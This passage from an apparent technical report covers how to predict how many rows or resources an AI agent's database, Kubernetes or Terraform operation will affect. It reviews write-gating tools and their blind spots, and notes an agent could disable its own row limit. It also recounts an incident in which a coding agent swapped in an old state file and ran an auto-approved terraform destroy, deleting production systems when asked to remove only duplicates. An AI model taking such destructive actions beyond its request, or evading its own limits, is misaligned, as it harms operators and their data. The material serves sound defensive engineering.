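All five systems tended to predict too few rows when a query had several joins, which is more dangerous for a safety check than predicting too many. Leis and colleagues attribute the underestimates to the independence assumption, which makes each extra filter appear to remove more rows than it does.

The percentages may not carry over exactly to agents' writes. The test ran read-only queries on data with many correlations, using PostgreSQL 9.4, which is long out of date. A join estimate also counts matching pairs, whereas a write changes each target row at most once. For example, an order that matches three rows in another table appears three times in the join but can be deleted only once. Counting these duplicates can raise the estimate, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel the usual underestimate.

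### Learned estimators in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tried to improve on planners by training models to predict row counts. *TiCard* (2025) keeps the planner and trains a model to correct its estimates. The model predicts log((1 + C) / (1 + E)), where C is the true count and E is the planner's estimate. For the Paris deletion, the correct value is log(20,001 / 1,001), or about 3.0, and reversing the formula turns the planner's estimate of 1,000 rows into 20,000. The model learns such corrections from statements that have already run, so it needs training examples with similar correlations.

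Estimators are still weak on large results, and large writes are the most important ones to catch. *LEARNT* (2026) tests estimators on `LIKE` filters, which search for text patterns, and reports that two earlier learned methods, E2E and CLIQUE, became less accurate as the true count grew. When more than ten rows matched, the paper's own method had at most half the q-error of most rivals; the exceptions were PostgreSQL and one other method. Joins are also still difficult to estimate. *Bespoke-Card* (2026), which generates a separate estimator for each workload, corrects its join estimates first because they are a dominant source of error.

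Some models also break rules that hold for true counts. For example, adding a condition to a filter can never make it match more rows, and *MonoM* (2025) proposes a metric for whether learned estimators respect this. An estimator that doesn't could give an agent a higher row count after the agent had narrowed its deletion. A model may also predict zero rows when some match. *ZeroCard* (2025) points out that q-error is undefined in that case, because it would divide by zero, and that evaluations often leave such failures out. Published averages can therefore omit the errors that matter most for safety.

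Most of this research aims to make queries faster, and q-error is a poor guide to that. *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) found that, for large errors, q-error had almost no correlation (about 0.05) with how much worse a query's plan was than the best one. The paper places the learned estimators now in use in that range. This matters less for a reach estimate, because its purpose is to supply the count itself. A learned estimator could be useful when counting the rows takes too long, but otherwise it is simpler to get the true number from the database.

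### Counting the rows first

The agent's tool can put the same filter into a read-only query:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE city = 'Paris' AND country = 'France';
```

This returns 20,000, which is exact at the moment it runs. With a suitable index, the count is quick. Without one, the database has to read the whole table, which may take minutes on a large one. As when counting files, the tool can stop at a limit, and here a result of 10,001 means "more than 10,000":

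```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM (
  SELECT 1 FROM customers
  WHERE city = 'Paris' AND country = 'France' LIMIT 10001
) AS matches;
```

The count query has to select the same rows as the write. MySQL allows `DELETE ... LIMIT 100`, for example, and a count that ignores the limit will be too high if more than 100 rows match. For a write with a join, the query should count distinct rows of the target table, because a join can return the same row several times. The query also has to read current data. PlanetScale's server automatically sends read queries to a replica, a copy that follows the main database, when one exists, so the count will be out of date if the replica is a few seconds behind.

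Even a correct count can go out of date before the write runs. PerSQL's *Propose / apply* describes a database service that counts the matching rows, shows the number to a person or a supervising agent, and issues a single-use token for the write. The token is tied to specific SQL and lasts ten minutes by default, but the rows that match can change before someone uses it.

Even if a transaction (a group of statements that the database applies together or not at all) repeats the count before the write, PostgreSQL's default settings let the write match rows that other users have added since that count. One way to prevent this is to save the primary keys (the unique identifiers) of the counted rows and add them to the write's filter. The write can then affect only rows that someone approved. Keeping the original conditions in the filter also excludes any customer who has moved away from Paris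 since the count.

### Running the write and rolling it back

The third method performs the write, reads the database's own count, and then cancels it:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE city = 'Paris' AND country = 'France';
-- PostgreSQL replies: DELETE 20000
ROLLBACK;
```

When the tool runs the write inside a transaction, the row count comes from the write itself, so there is no second query that might select different rows. This also reveals errors, such as a deletion that a database rule forbids. If the count is acceptable, the tool can issue `COMMIT` instead of `ROLLBACK`, and nothing can change between the check and the write because they are the same operation. This works well for an automatic limit but badly when a person has to decide, because the transaction stays open while they think.

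An open transaction locks every row it has changed, so other users must wait to change those rows. *Intercepting Write Transactions During the Optimization Phase*, from Huawei Cloud's documentation for its MySQL service, states that a rollback typically takes as long as the original operation and holds the locks throughout. In one of its examples, an update of 32,275 rows takes 43.55 seconds. If the rollback took as long, previewing that update by running it and rolling it back would lock the rows for almost a minute and a half, and the real update would then lock them again. PostgreSQL rolls back almost instantly, but a rolled-back update leaves unwanted row versions on disk that the database must clean up later.

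A rollback does not undo everything. Socket's *sw-postgres-mcp* (2026), a catalogue page, reproduces the documentation of a small agent tool that previews writes in this way. It warns that a trigger (code the database runs automatically when data changes) may call an outside service during the preview, and a rollback cannot retract that call. It also lists PostgreSQL's `NOTIFY` messages among the effects that survive, which is wrong because PostgreSQL delivers them only if the transaction commits. Previewing an insertion also uses up automatically generated ID numbers, which leaves harmless gaps in the numbering. The reported count omits rows that foreign keys or triggers change in other tables.

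`EXPLAIN ANALYZE` can give the same number, but it executes the statement to do so. PostgreSQL's documentation advises wrapping it in `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK` when the statement is a write. Cockroach Labs, whose CockroachDB database has the same command, warns that it "is not a dry run". The command is easy to misread because `EXPLAIN` alone only plans the statement and `ANALYZE` alone only refreshes statistics. A checker that treats every statement beginning with `EXPLAIN` as read-only would let through an `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` that deletes 20,000 customers.

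### Rows matched and rows changed

A row can match an update without changing. Consider this statement:

```
UPDATE customers SET country = 'France' WHERE city = 'Paris';
```

In the example table, 20,000 rows match, but the country in all of them is already France. MySQL would report 20,000 rows matched and 0 changed. PostgreSQL would report 20,000 updated, because it writes a new version of each row even when the values are the same. The default "affected rows" figure in MySQL's programming interface counts only changed rows, so a tool may display 0 for MySQL and 20,000 for PostgreSQL.

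The number of rows changed is a better measure of damage to the data than the number matched. A count query can predict it by excluding rows that already hold the new value. In PostgreSQL, the added condition is `AND country IS DISTINCT FROM 'France'`, which also handles `NULL` values correctly. The number of rows matched is still useful for predicting locks and load.

### Dropping and truncating whole tables

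`TRUNCATE` empties a table, and `DROP TABLE` removes the table itself. Neither has a filter, so every row is lost. An estimator can count the rows or, when speed matters more than accuracy, read the approximate total from the planner's statistics.

The database's reply to a change in a table's structure doesn't include a row count, so the tool on Socket's page reports 0 affected rows for every such change. It would report 0 for `ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN email`, even though that statement would erase an email address from up to a million rows. To compensate, the tool sends all such changes to a person, along with the table's name. A better preview would also show how many rows the table has and how many of them hold a value in the column being dropped.

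Only some databases can roll back a `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`. MySQL commits these statements immediately, so they can't be rolled back. PostgreSQL can roll them back while the transaction is open, but until the transaction ends they block even reads of the table. Backstop's *Risk classification*, which documents a tool that screens database writes, states that a `TRUNCATE` can't be rolled back, which is true of MySQL but not of PostgreSQL. A PostgreSQL preview tool that runs a statement and then rolls it back would permanently drop the table if used to preview a `DROP TABLE` in MySQL.

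### Row limits

MySQL's safe-updates mode (`sql_safe_updates`) is off by default. When it is on, an update without a filter produces an error, as BestHub shows. The mode also rejects a filter that cannot use an index, unless the statement has a `LIMIT`. Whether a statement runs therefore depends more on the table's indexes than on how many rows will change. MySQL rejects the Paris deletion if neither `city` nor `country` has an index, but deletes all 20,000 rows if `city` has one.

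Huawei Cloud's feature uses a numeric row limit, which must be at least 10,000. The administrator also chooses a mode for cases where the server can't get an accurate count in advance. `ESTIMATED` mode compares the planner's estimate with the limit, and `PRECISE` mode lets the statement run. In the update that took 43.55 seconds, the estimate was 22,224 rows and the limit was 22,223. `ESTIMATED` mode blocked the update, but `PRECISE` mode let it change 32,275 rows. With a limit of 30,000, `ESTIMATED` mode would also have let it through, because the estimate was too low.

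Both MySQL settings can also apply to a single session, and Huawei Cloud's examples change the limit with an ordinary `SET` statement. An agent that can send any SQL might be able to turn off its own limit, so a tool that relies on the limit has to block such statements.

### How agents' database tools would treat the Paris deletion

Several tools now preview an agent's writes, but they get the row count from different sources. Tabularis' *MCP Approval Gates* describes a database application that pauses an agent's write and shows the user the statement and its `EXPLAIN` plan. *MaxAffectedRowsAllowedDelete* (2026), from the database change management company Liquibase, documents a check that runs a deletion, counts the rows and rolls the deletion back. This check is not specific to agents. The table applies each tool's documented default rules to the Paris example, assuming the agent has permission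 to write and nobody has created extra statistics.

| Tool | Source of the row count | Response to the 20,000-row deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PlanetScale's server | None | Its rule about missing filters does not stop it |
| Tabularis | Planner's estimate | Asks a person, who sees an estimate of about 1,000 rows |
| PerSQL | `SELECT COUNT(*)` with the same filter | Returns 20,000 and a token for running the deletion |
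| sw-postgres-mcp | Runs the write and rolls it back | Refuses, because the count is above 10,000 |
| Liquibase | Runs the write and rolls it back | Reports that the count is above 50, but only as information |

The reviewer using Tabularis has the weakest basis for a decision, because the row count on screen is one-twentieth of the actual number. Backstop uses the same kind of estimate and also shows it as a share of the table, so this deletion would appear to affect 0.1% of customers instead of 2%.

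The tool on Socket's page has the strictest procedure. It lets a write run without approval if the preview finds at most 100 rows, and asks a person to approve writes that match 101 to 10,000. Its token works only for the exact statement and values in the preview. When the agent redeems the token for an update or deletion, the tool refuses to commit if the set of matching rows has changed since the preview.

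A label can obscure whether a figure is a count or an estimate. PerSQL calls its figure `estimatedAffectedRows` even though it comes from a real count. It returns no figure for some statements, such as an insertion that copies rows from a query, and a program that reads the missing value as zero would treat an insertion of unknown size as harmless.

A count can also be accurate when the query selects the wrong rows. If an agent meant to delete 20,000 inactive customers but wrote a filter that selects 20,000 active ones, the number would look right. Glama's *mutation_preview* describes a tool that shows up to 20 sample rows beside its estimate, and a reviewer could catch this error by reading the first few.

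## Cascading deletes, triggers and other logic on the server

A row count for a SQL write covers only the rows the statement selects. The database may then change rows in other tables, because its designers set rules that run when certain rows change. For example, deleting one customer can also remove hundreds of orders and messages. Applications and cloud platforms have similar rules, such as the one that tied Railway's backups to their volume.

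### What a deletion does to linked rows

A foreign key is a column, or group of columns, whose values must match a row in another table. For example, `customer_id` in an `orders` table identifies a row in `customers`, which makes `customers` the parent table and `orders` the child. *Cascade Deletes*, a guide from the PostgreSQL hosting company Supabase, lists five actions a designer can choose for the child rows when someone deletes their parent row. PostgreSQL stores the choice as a one-letter code.

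| Action | Effect on the child rows | Code |
|---|---|---|
| `CASCADE` | The database deletes them too | c |
| `SET NULL` | They stay, but lose their link to the parent | n |
| `SET DEFAULT` | They stay, and their link changes to a default value | d |
| `RESTRICT` | They stay, and the database refuses to delete the parent | r |
| `NO ACTION` | The same, but the designer can postpone the check until the transaction ends | a |

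`NO ACTION` applies when the designer doesn't choose an action. According to MySQL's *FOREIGN KEY Constraints*, InnoDB, which normally stores MySQL's data, treats `NO ACTION` exactly like `RESTRICT` and does not accept `SET DEFAULT`.

The statement `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 42` looks the same under all five actions. To find out which apply, an estimator has to read the database's catalogue, the tables in which it describes its own structure. In PostgreSQL, this query lists every foreign key that points to `customers`:

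```
SELECT conrelid::regclass AS child, conname, confdeltype
FROM pg_constraint
WHERE contype = 'f' AND confrelid = 'customers'::regclass;
```

### Counting a cascade

The estimator can then follow the foreign keys outwards from the target table:

1. Put the rows that the statement selects into a set of rows to delete.
2. For each table with new rows in the set, list the foreign keys that point to it.
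3. Where the action is `CASCADE`, find the child rows linked to the new rows, and add any that the set does not already contain.
4. Where the action is `SET NULL` or `SET DEFAULT`, put the child rows on a separate list of changed rows.
5. Where the action is `RESTRICT` or `NO ACTION`, record any child rows that could block the deletion.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the set stops growing.

Suppose customer 42 has placed orders and opened support tickets, and every foreign key uses `CASCADE`.

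| Table | Linked to | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| `customers` | – | 1 |
| `orders` | `customers` | 40 |
| `order_lines` | `orders` | 120 |
| `tickets` | `customers` | 15 |
| `messages` | `tickets` | 60 |
| Total | | 236 |

Each count is an ordinary read-only query. For the order lines, it is:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM order_lines
WHERE order_id IN (SELECT id FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 42);
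```

Adding up the counts works here because only one route leads to each table. If tickets could also refer to orders, the same ticket might be counted twice, which is why step 3 collects rows instead of totals.

Collecting rows also handles cycles. Suppose each row in a `categories` table has a `parent_id` that can refer to another row in the same table. Deleting a category with 5 subcategories, each with 20 of its own, removes 1 + 5 + 100 = 106 rows. An estimator that continues until it finds no new rows counts all 106, and it still finishes if two rows refer to each other. If it stopped on returning to a table it had already visited, it would count only 1. MySQL allows deletes to cascade within one table, but it limits any cascade to 15 levels.

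Rows that could block the deletion are harder to assess. In an example from Supabase's guide, Elizabeth is the parent of Charles and Diana, and William's row names Charles as his father. With `RESTRICT` on the father link, deleting Elizabeth fails and removes no rows, even though the links from Charles and Diana to her use `CASCADE`. The guide then postpones the father check to the end of the transaction and adds a `CASCADE` link from William to his mother, Diana. The deletion now succeeds because the cascade through Diana removes William before the check runs. An estimator must therefore trace the whole cascade to determine which child rows would survive before it can evaluate postponed checks.

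Permissions can also make the count too low. PostgreSQL can hide some rows of a table from some users, but cascades delete hidden rows too, so an agent may delete rows that its own count could not include. The agent needs permission to delete the customer but not the orders, because PostgreSQL runs the cascade with the permissions of the child table's owner.

When a MySQL session has `foreign_key_checks` turned off, as is common during bulk imports, MySQL ignores foreign keys and deletes don't cascade. Deleting customer 42 in such a session would remove one row and leave 40 orders that refer to a customer who no longer exists.

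### Why the database reports one row

The deletion in Supabase's example removed four rows from three tables, and PostgreSQL returned `DELETE 1`. PostgreSQL's manual defines this figure as "the number of rows deleted", but it counts only rows in the table that the statement names. Deleting customer 42 would therefore also return `DELETE 1`.

MySQL has also left cascaded rows out of its affected-row counts for decades. Nasibullin (2004) reported the problem in *Multi-table DELETE and Foreign Key (bad affected rows)*, and InnoDB's developer, Heikki Tuuri, called the omission a "known design deficiency". Percona, a database services company, later tested an update that changed a product's identifier. `EXPLAIN` predicted one row and MySQL reported one row changed, but the update also changed 897 rows in a table of orders. Only a server-wide counter rose by the correct total of 898.

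This undermines previews that run a write, read the reported count and roll back. For customer 42, the tool on Socket's page would count 1 row and proceed without approval, although the delete would remove 236 rows and the tool's limit is 100. The error grows with the size of the deletion. If all 20,000 customers in Paris had as many linked rows as this one, deleting them would remove 4.72 million rows, but the reported count would be 20,000.

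In PostgreSQL, a preview of this kind can instead get the full figure from the `pg_stat_xact_user_tables` view, which shows how many rows a transaction has inserted, updated and deleted in each table. Reading the view before and after the deletion, then rolling back, would reveal all 236. MySQL 9.6 moved cascades from InnoDB into the main SQL engine, and Oracle, which owns MySQL, says the server's row statistics now include them. The count that a program receives after each statement is not in Oracle's list of changes in behaviour, so a tool should still treat that count as the direct effect only.

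The same change affects anyone who estimates reach from past activity. Before version 9.6, MySQL's binary log, the record of changes that other systems copy from, often left out rows that a cascade had changed. Marcelo Altmann, an engineer quoted by InfoQ (2026), writes that some users discovered the gap only when data in those systems stopped matching. An estimator trained on such a log would learn that deleting a customer typically affects one row.

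### Dropping and truncating with CASCADE

`CASCADE` has a different meaning in `DROP TABLE`. PostgreSQL refuses to drop a table while other objects depend on it, and the error message shown in its manual lists each of them. Attempting the drop without `CASCADE` therefore previews the dependent objects, but the attempt has to run in a transaction that ends in a rollback, because it succeeds if nothing depends on the table. In the manual's example, adding `CASCADE` would remove the foreign key that links orders to products but leave the orders in place.

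`TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` is far more destructive. It empties `customers`, every table with a foreign key to it, and every table that refers to those in turn, regardless of the keys' `ON DELETE` actions. The correct count is the total number of rows in all these tables, including orders with no customer.

### What the triggers will do

A trigger runs an action when an event occurs, such as a deletion from `orders`, and often only if a condition is met. Suppose one trigger copies each deleted order to `order_archive`, and another returns the goods on each deleted order line to `stock`. Deleting customer 42 then also inserts 40 rows into `order_archive` and updates up to 120 rows in `stock`, fewer if several lines are for the same product. The total rises from 236 rows to as many as 396.

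An estimator can find these effects by reading the triggers' definitions. In 1992, Alexander Aiken, Jennifer Widom and Joseph Hellerstein described how to analyse triggers with a triggering graph. Each node is a trigger, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first one's action can cause the event that starts the second. The triggers must eventually stop if the graph has no cycles, but might not if it has one. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein also analysed whether the order in which triggers run can change the final contents of the database.

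To estimate reach, the estimator uses the same graph but starts from the triggers on every table in the cascade, follows the arrows, and collects each table that an action writes to. If it can read every action in full, its list will include every table the triggers could change, but it may also include some they would not. Suppose a third trigger orders new goods whenever a stock level falls. The graph contains an arrow to it because returning goods updates `stock`, but a return only raises the level, so it would never set off this trigger. To remove that arrow, the estimator must compare the values one action writes with the next trigger's condition, as well as match the names of tables and events.

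Triggers can also make the reported count too low, even for the table named in the statement. According to PostgreSQL's manual, a trigger that runs before a row is deleted can cancel the deletion, and the count excludes any row whose deletion was cancelled. Some designers use this for "soft" deletion, where the trigger writes the date in a `deleted_at` column and cancels the real deletion. PostgreSQL then reports `DELETE 0` even though the trigger has changed every matching row.

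### Cascades and triggers in MySQL

Whether a cascade starts triggers on the child tables depends on the database. It does in PostgreSQL, but for most of MySQL's history it did not. The bug report *Triggers not executed following foreign key updates/deletes* (Barnir, 2005) demonstrates this. Barnir added a trigger that counted updates to a table of employees, then deleted a department that had five employees. The foreign key set all five employees' links to the department to `NULL`, but the counter stayed at 0. A direct update to one employee raised it to 1. The bug report stayed open until March 2026.

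MySQL (2026) released the fix in version 9.7 on 21 April, but it is off by default. According to Oracle, child triggers run only when `enable_cascade_triggers` is on and `innodb_native_foreign_keys` is off. MySQL's page on foreign keys for version 9.7 still states that cascades do not activate triggers, which is wrong when the feature is on.

With the default settings, deleting customer 42 in MySQL removes 236 rows and leaves the archive and stock levels unchanged. A team that relied on `order_archive` to recover from a mistaken deletion would not find the 40 orders there. An estimator has to read `enable_cascade_triggers` in the session that will run the statement, because each session can set its own value.

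MySQL's *WL#17024*, the design document for the feature, also sets limits. A statement fails and MySQL undoes its changes if its cascades involve more than 30 tables in total or if a trigger on a child table tries to modify the parent. The estimator should predict an error if its graph shows either condition.

### Triggers that escape the analysis

Some triggers assemble their SQL while they run. This line from a PostgreSQL trigger deletes a customer's rows from whichever table the variable `target` names:

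```
EXECUTE format('DELETE FROM %I WHERE customer_id = $1', target)
  USING OLD.id;
```

If the trigger reads `target` from a settings table, its definition does not name the table that the trigger will delete from. The estimator could look up the current setting, but in general `target` can come from any calculation, and predicting it is as hard as predicting which files a script will delete. PostgreSQL's catalogue stores the body of such a function as plain text and does not record which tables the function uses.

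A trigger can also call an outside service if an administrator has installed an extension that allows it. Reading the trigger's definition may reveal the service's address, but the database can't be used to trace the effects any further because it has no description of what the service does next. The service might send an email or, like a webhook, start another program.

An estimator should mark the reach as unknown when a trigger builds SQL as it runs or when a statement leads to a request outside the database. The SQL that a trigger builds can affect at most the tables that the trigger's account can write to, plus whatever cascades from those tables. A preview that runs the statement and rolls it back would give the actual figure for changes inside the database, but it would still send the outside request.

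### Cascades in application code

Many applications handle linked records in their own code. In Django, a Python web framework, a developer writes `on_delete=CASCADE` beside a foreign key, and by default Django carries out the cascade itself. Calling `customer.delete()` runs Django's collector, which follows the links between types of record, much as the algorithm above does, and then issues the deletions. It returns the total number of records deleted and a breakdown by type. For customer 42, the total would be 236, whereas the database returns 1.

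Django's administration site uses the collector as a preview. When someone chooses to delete a record, a confirmation page shows how many records of each type would be deleted and lists them individually. It also lists any records that block the deletion and any record types the user lacks permission to delete. The page doesn't show records that would only lose their link to a deleted record, or anything the developer has programmed to happen after a deletion, such as removing uploaded files from storage. An agent can use the same preview only if a developer gives it a tool that runs the collector without deleting anything.

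An estimator that reads only the database's catalogue gets the wrong answer for such an application. Django normally creates its foreign keys in PostgreSQL with `NO ACTION` and a postponed check, so the estimator would predict that deleting customer 42 will fail because 40 orders refer to it. That prediction is correct if the agent sends SQL straight to the database, but it is wrong by 236 rows if the agent goes through the application.

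Even two delete calls in the same application can have different effects. In Ruby on Rails, another web framework, `customer.destroy` follows the application's rules for linked records, while `customer.delete` ignores them and sends a single SQL statement.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, records the owner of each dependent object in that object's `ownerReferences` field. After someone deletes an owner, a garbage collector deletes its dependents. A Deployment describes how to run a program. It owns a ReplicaSet, which owns the Pods that hold the running containers. Deleting a Deployment with three Pods therefore removes at least five objects. It may remove up to ten more, because Kubernetes by default keeps ten old ReplicaSets so that users can return to earlier versions.

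A caller can list an object's dependents before deleting it, but Kubernetes has no built-in command for this. The caller has to list the objects of each type, keep those whose `ownerReferences` match, and repeat the search for each one it finds. Unlike a foreign-key cascade, Kubernetes keeps an object with several owners until all of them are gone. The estimate also depends on the command's flags, because `--cascade=orphan` leaves the dependents running.

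A namespace is a named division of a cluster, and deleting one deletes everything in it. `kubectl get all` looks like the obvious preview, but despite its name it leaves out passwords, configuration, requests for storage and many other types. A fuller list comes from asking for each type in turn, here for a namespace called `shop`:

```
kubectl api-resources --verbs=list --namespaced -o name |
  xargs -n 1 kubectl get --ignore-not-found --show-kind -n shop
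```

If the caller has no permission to list a type, Kubernetes returns an error, so the gap is at least visible. Even a complete list omits the disks, because a request for storage belongs to a namespace, while the volume that satisfies it belongs to the whole cluster. If Kubernetes created the volume automatically, the policy is usually to delete the disk along with the request. The estimator has to follow each request to its volume and read the policy there.

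Deleting a custom resource definition can have the widest reach. A definition adds a new type of object to the cluster, such as a `Database` type for managing a company's databases. Deleting the definition deletes every object of that type in every namespace, along with whatever those objects own. Running `kubectl get databases --all-namespaces` beforehand would list the `Database` objects. A definition is often in the same installation file as the program that uses it, so an agent that removes one team's copy of the program with `kubectl delete -f install.yaml` could delete every other team's databases too.

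### Resource groups and business records

Cloud providers and business software also have deletions that extend beyond the item a call names.

| Item deleted | What goes with it | How to list it first |
|---|---|---|
| Azure resource group | Every resource in the group | `az resource list --resource-group NAME` |
| AWS resource group | Nothing: the resources stay | `aws resource-groups list-group-resources` |
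| AWS CloudFormation stack | The resources it created, except those marked for keeping | `aws cloudformation list-stack-resources` |
| Salesforce account | Its contacts and sales opportunities, among other records | Read which types cascade, then count each |
| WordPress user | The user's posts, unless the call reassigns them | Search for posts by author |

An estimator that treated "resource group" as the same concept in Azure and AWS would be badly wrong about one of them. Azure's list of the resources in a group can also be incomplete. When a customer creates a managed Kubernetes cluster, Azure puts the cluster's machines and disks in a second resource group. Deleting the first group deletes the cluster and with it the second group, which does not appear in the first group's list.

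Salesforce, which companies use to track customers, gives a caller nearly everything the foreign-key algorithm needs. Its description of each record type lists the types linked to it, with one flag for links that cascade and another for links that block a deletion. The caller can then count the records of each type. Salesforce warns that some cascades delete records the user has no permission to view, so the count may be too low, as in PostgreSQL.

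In WordPress, which runs websites, a request to delete a user has a `reassign` parameter that determines what happens to the user's posts. Setting it to another user's identifier makes that user the author of the posts, while setting it to `false` removes them. Deleting an author with 300 posts affects all 300 in both cases, but they stay on the site only if they are reassigned.

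## Dry runs and change plans, and what they leave out

To follow a cascade, an estimator has to reconstruct the target system's rules from its catalogue or documentation. In a dry run, the target system works out the effects itself, usually for a single request. Some tools also offer a change plan, which lists everything a set of edits would create, alter or delete.

### How Terraform makes a plan

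Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, manages cloud resources such as servers, networks and databases. Its users write a configuration, which is a set of text files describing the resources they want. Terraform also keeps a state file that records which real resource matches each description. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, planning has three steps:

1. Terraform asks the cloud provider for the current settings of every resource in the state file, and updates its record of them.
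2. It compares those settings with the configuration.
3. It lists the actions that would make the real resources match the configuration.

Each action creates a resource, updates it in place, deletes it or replaces it. In a replacement, Terraform deletes the resource and creates a new one, and a very small edit can cause this. Suppose a configuration describes an unencrypted database at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and an agent changes `storage_encrypted` from `false` to `true`. AWS cannot encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform plans to delete it and create an empty one. The plan ends with this line:

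```
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The edit changes one setting, but the line shows "0 to change" because Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion.

### Counting deletions and replacements

A program can get the same information from the plan's JSON output, a structured text format. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* describes a list called `resource_changes`, in which each entry has an `actions` field. A plain deletion has the value `["delete"]`. A replacement has `["delete","create"]` or `["create","delete"]`, depending on which step comes first. These commands save a plan and count both, using the JSON tool `jq`:

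```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan | jq '
  [.resource_changes[]? | .change.actions | select(index("delete"))]
  | {deleted:  (map(select(length == 1)) | length),
     replaced: (map(select(length == 2)) | length)}'
```

For the encryption example, the result is 0 deleted and 1 replaced. A checker that needs only one number can count every entry containing `delete`, which would also catch any combination HashiCorp adds later. The `replace_paths` field lists the setting that forced a replacement, here `storage_encrypted`, so a reviewer can see which edit to undo.

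These figures count resources, so a database with two million rows counts the same as an unused firewall rule. The `before` field holds the resource's current settings, which give some idea of what a deletion would destroy. For an AWS database, these include `delete_automated_backups`, which is true by default, and `skip_final_snapshot`, which determines whether AWS makes a last copy before deleting.

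The JSON can also contain passwords. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* shows a secret stored in plain text in a plan file even though the user had marked it as sensitive. A tool that sends a plan to a language model for review should therefore include only the actions and resource names.

### What a Terraform plan leaves out

Terraform cannot predict what will happen to resources that are missing from its state file. If Terraform had managed the PocketOS volume, for example, a plan to delete it would have listed only the volume's deletion, not the loss of its backups. Deleting a Kubernetes cluster may also appear as one item, even though hundreds of programs run inside it.

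Some values, such as the identifier of a new server, don't exist until Terraform applies the plan. The plan's JSON marks them under `after_unknown`. If one of these values feeds a setting that can't change in place, Terraform usually plans a replacement, which makes the estimate too high if the final value turns out to match the old one. Terraform can also produce a partial plan, which it marks by setting the `complete` field to `false`, and at least one more round of planning must then follow.

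A configuration can attach scripts, called provisioners, to a resource. Terraform runs them when it applies the plan, but the list of changes does not show what they will do. The JSON's `configuration` section lists them, so a checker can find them there and report the reach as unknown.

Two options make a Terraform plan less reliable. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform doesn't check the current state of existing resources before planning, so it misses changes made outside Terraform. With `-target`, it plans only for the chosen resources and their dependencies, so the plan may show far fewer changes than one for the whole configuration.

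The state file can also be wrong. If it is empty, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it is already running. Refreshing doesn't help, because Terraform refreshes only the resources the state file lists.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, lost its production systems on 26 February 2026 after its operator's coding agent, Claude Code, used Terraform with two different state files. The operator, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his alexeyondata blog.

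Grigorev was moving another website to AWS. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, although the agent had advised keeping the two separate. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to create everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

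Grigorev asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and gave it an archive of the old Terraform folder for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource in the state file. Because the old file listed the production systems, the command deleted the database, network, container cluster, load balancers and automated backups. Grigorev's timeline describes the command as auto-approved, meaning Terraform did not wait for anyone to review the plan. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and used it to restore the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

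Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but Terraform could delete production only once it had the old, accurate state file. The first plan was a useful warning to Grigorev because it listed resources to create, even though the system already existed. A plan for the `destroy` command would have listed the production database, so reviewing that plan might have prevented the loss.

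Even then, a hurried reviewer could have approved it. The duplicates and the originals came from the same configuration, so many would have had the same names in Terraform. The reviewer would have needed their AWS identifiers or creation dates to tell them apart. The duplicates were about an hour old, and a tool that blocked the deletion of anything older would have stopped the command.

### Previews in Kubernetes, CloudFormation, Azure and EC2

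In Kubernetes, adding `--dry-run=server` to a command sends the real request to the cluster but tells the server not to store the result. *KEP-576* (2018), the feature's design document, specifies that the server still validates the request, merges it with the existing object and runs the admission controllers, which are programs that can reject or alter a request. The response shows the object almost exactly as the cluster would store it, without generated values such as its unique identifier. Knative, an add-on for running web services on Kubernetes, also applies its own checks and defaults during a dry run, according to its *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*.

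An admission controller might call an outside service, so a preview could have real effects. To prevent this, the Kubernetes server processes a dry run only if every admission controller declares that it has no side effects during dry runs (Kubernetes, 2019). This check is stricter than previewing a SQL write by rolling it back, where a trigger can still send an outside request.

Most effects of a Kubernetes change come later, when other programs respond to the stored object. A dry run stores nothing, so these programs never respond. For example, `kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server` reports that the namespace would be deleted but does not list its contents. A dry run of a new Deployment can succeed even if its container image does not exist. The weaker `--dry-run=client` option only prints what the caller would send, without having the server check it.

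CloudFormation is AWS's equivalent of Terraform, and it manages resources in groups called stacks. Its change sets list the resources that an edited template would add, modify or remove. Each modification has a `Replacement` value of `True`, `False` or `Conditional`. A reach estimate should count `True` as a deletion and `Conditional` as a possible one. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* explains that when CloudFormation may or may not replace a resource, it can't determine whether references to that resource will change, so the uncertainty can spread to other resources.

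A change set can also omit whole stacks. AWS's *Change sets for nested stacks* notes that the AWS command line leaves out nested stacks (stacks inside other stacks) unless the caller adds `--include-nested-stacks`, so a preview without that option could miss the removal of a database in a nested stack. An ordinary change set also does not show changes that someone has made by hand, because it compares the new template with the old one.

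AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* also warns that a change set does not guarantee a successful update. CloudFormation now checks beforehand for three common causes of failure, including attempts to delete a storage bucket that still contains files. AWS says only that these checks reduce the likelihood of failure. An update that fails halfway may affect resources that the change set never listed.

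Azure's what-if operation compares a template with the resources that exist now, and its result depends on the deployment mode. For example, a resource group might contain a web app and a database, while the template describes only the web app. In incremental mode, the default, what-if labels the database `Ignore`, because the deployment would leave it unchanged. In complete mode, it labels the database `Delete`. An agent that previews the template in incremental mode but deploys it in complete mode could delete a database that the preview labeled `Ignore`.

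What-if also uses `Ignore` for the resources that remain when it stops expanding nested templates, which happens after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes. In a very large deployment, a checker should treat that label as unknown. What-if can also overestimate changes by reporting that a deployment will remove a property when Azure will fill it in again with a default value.

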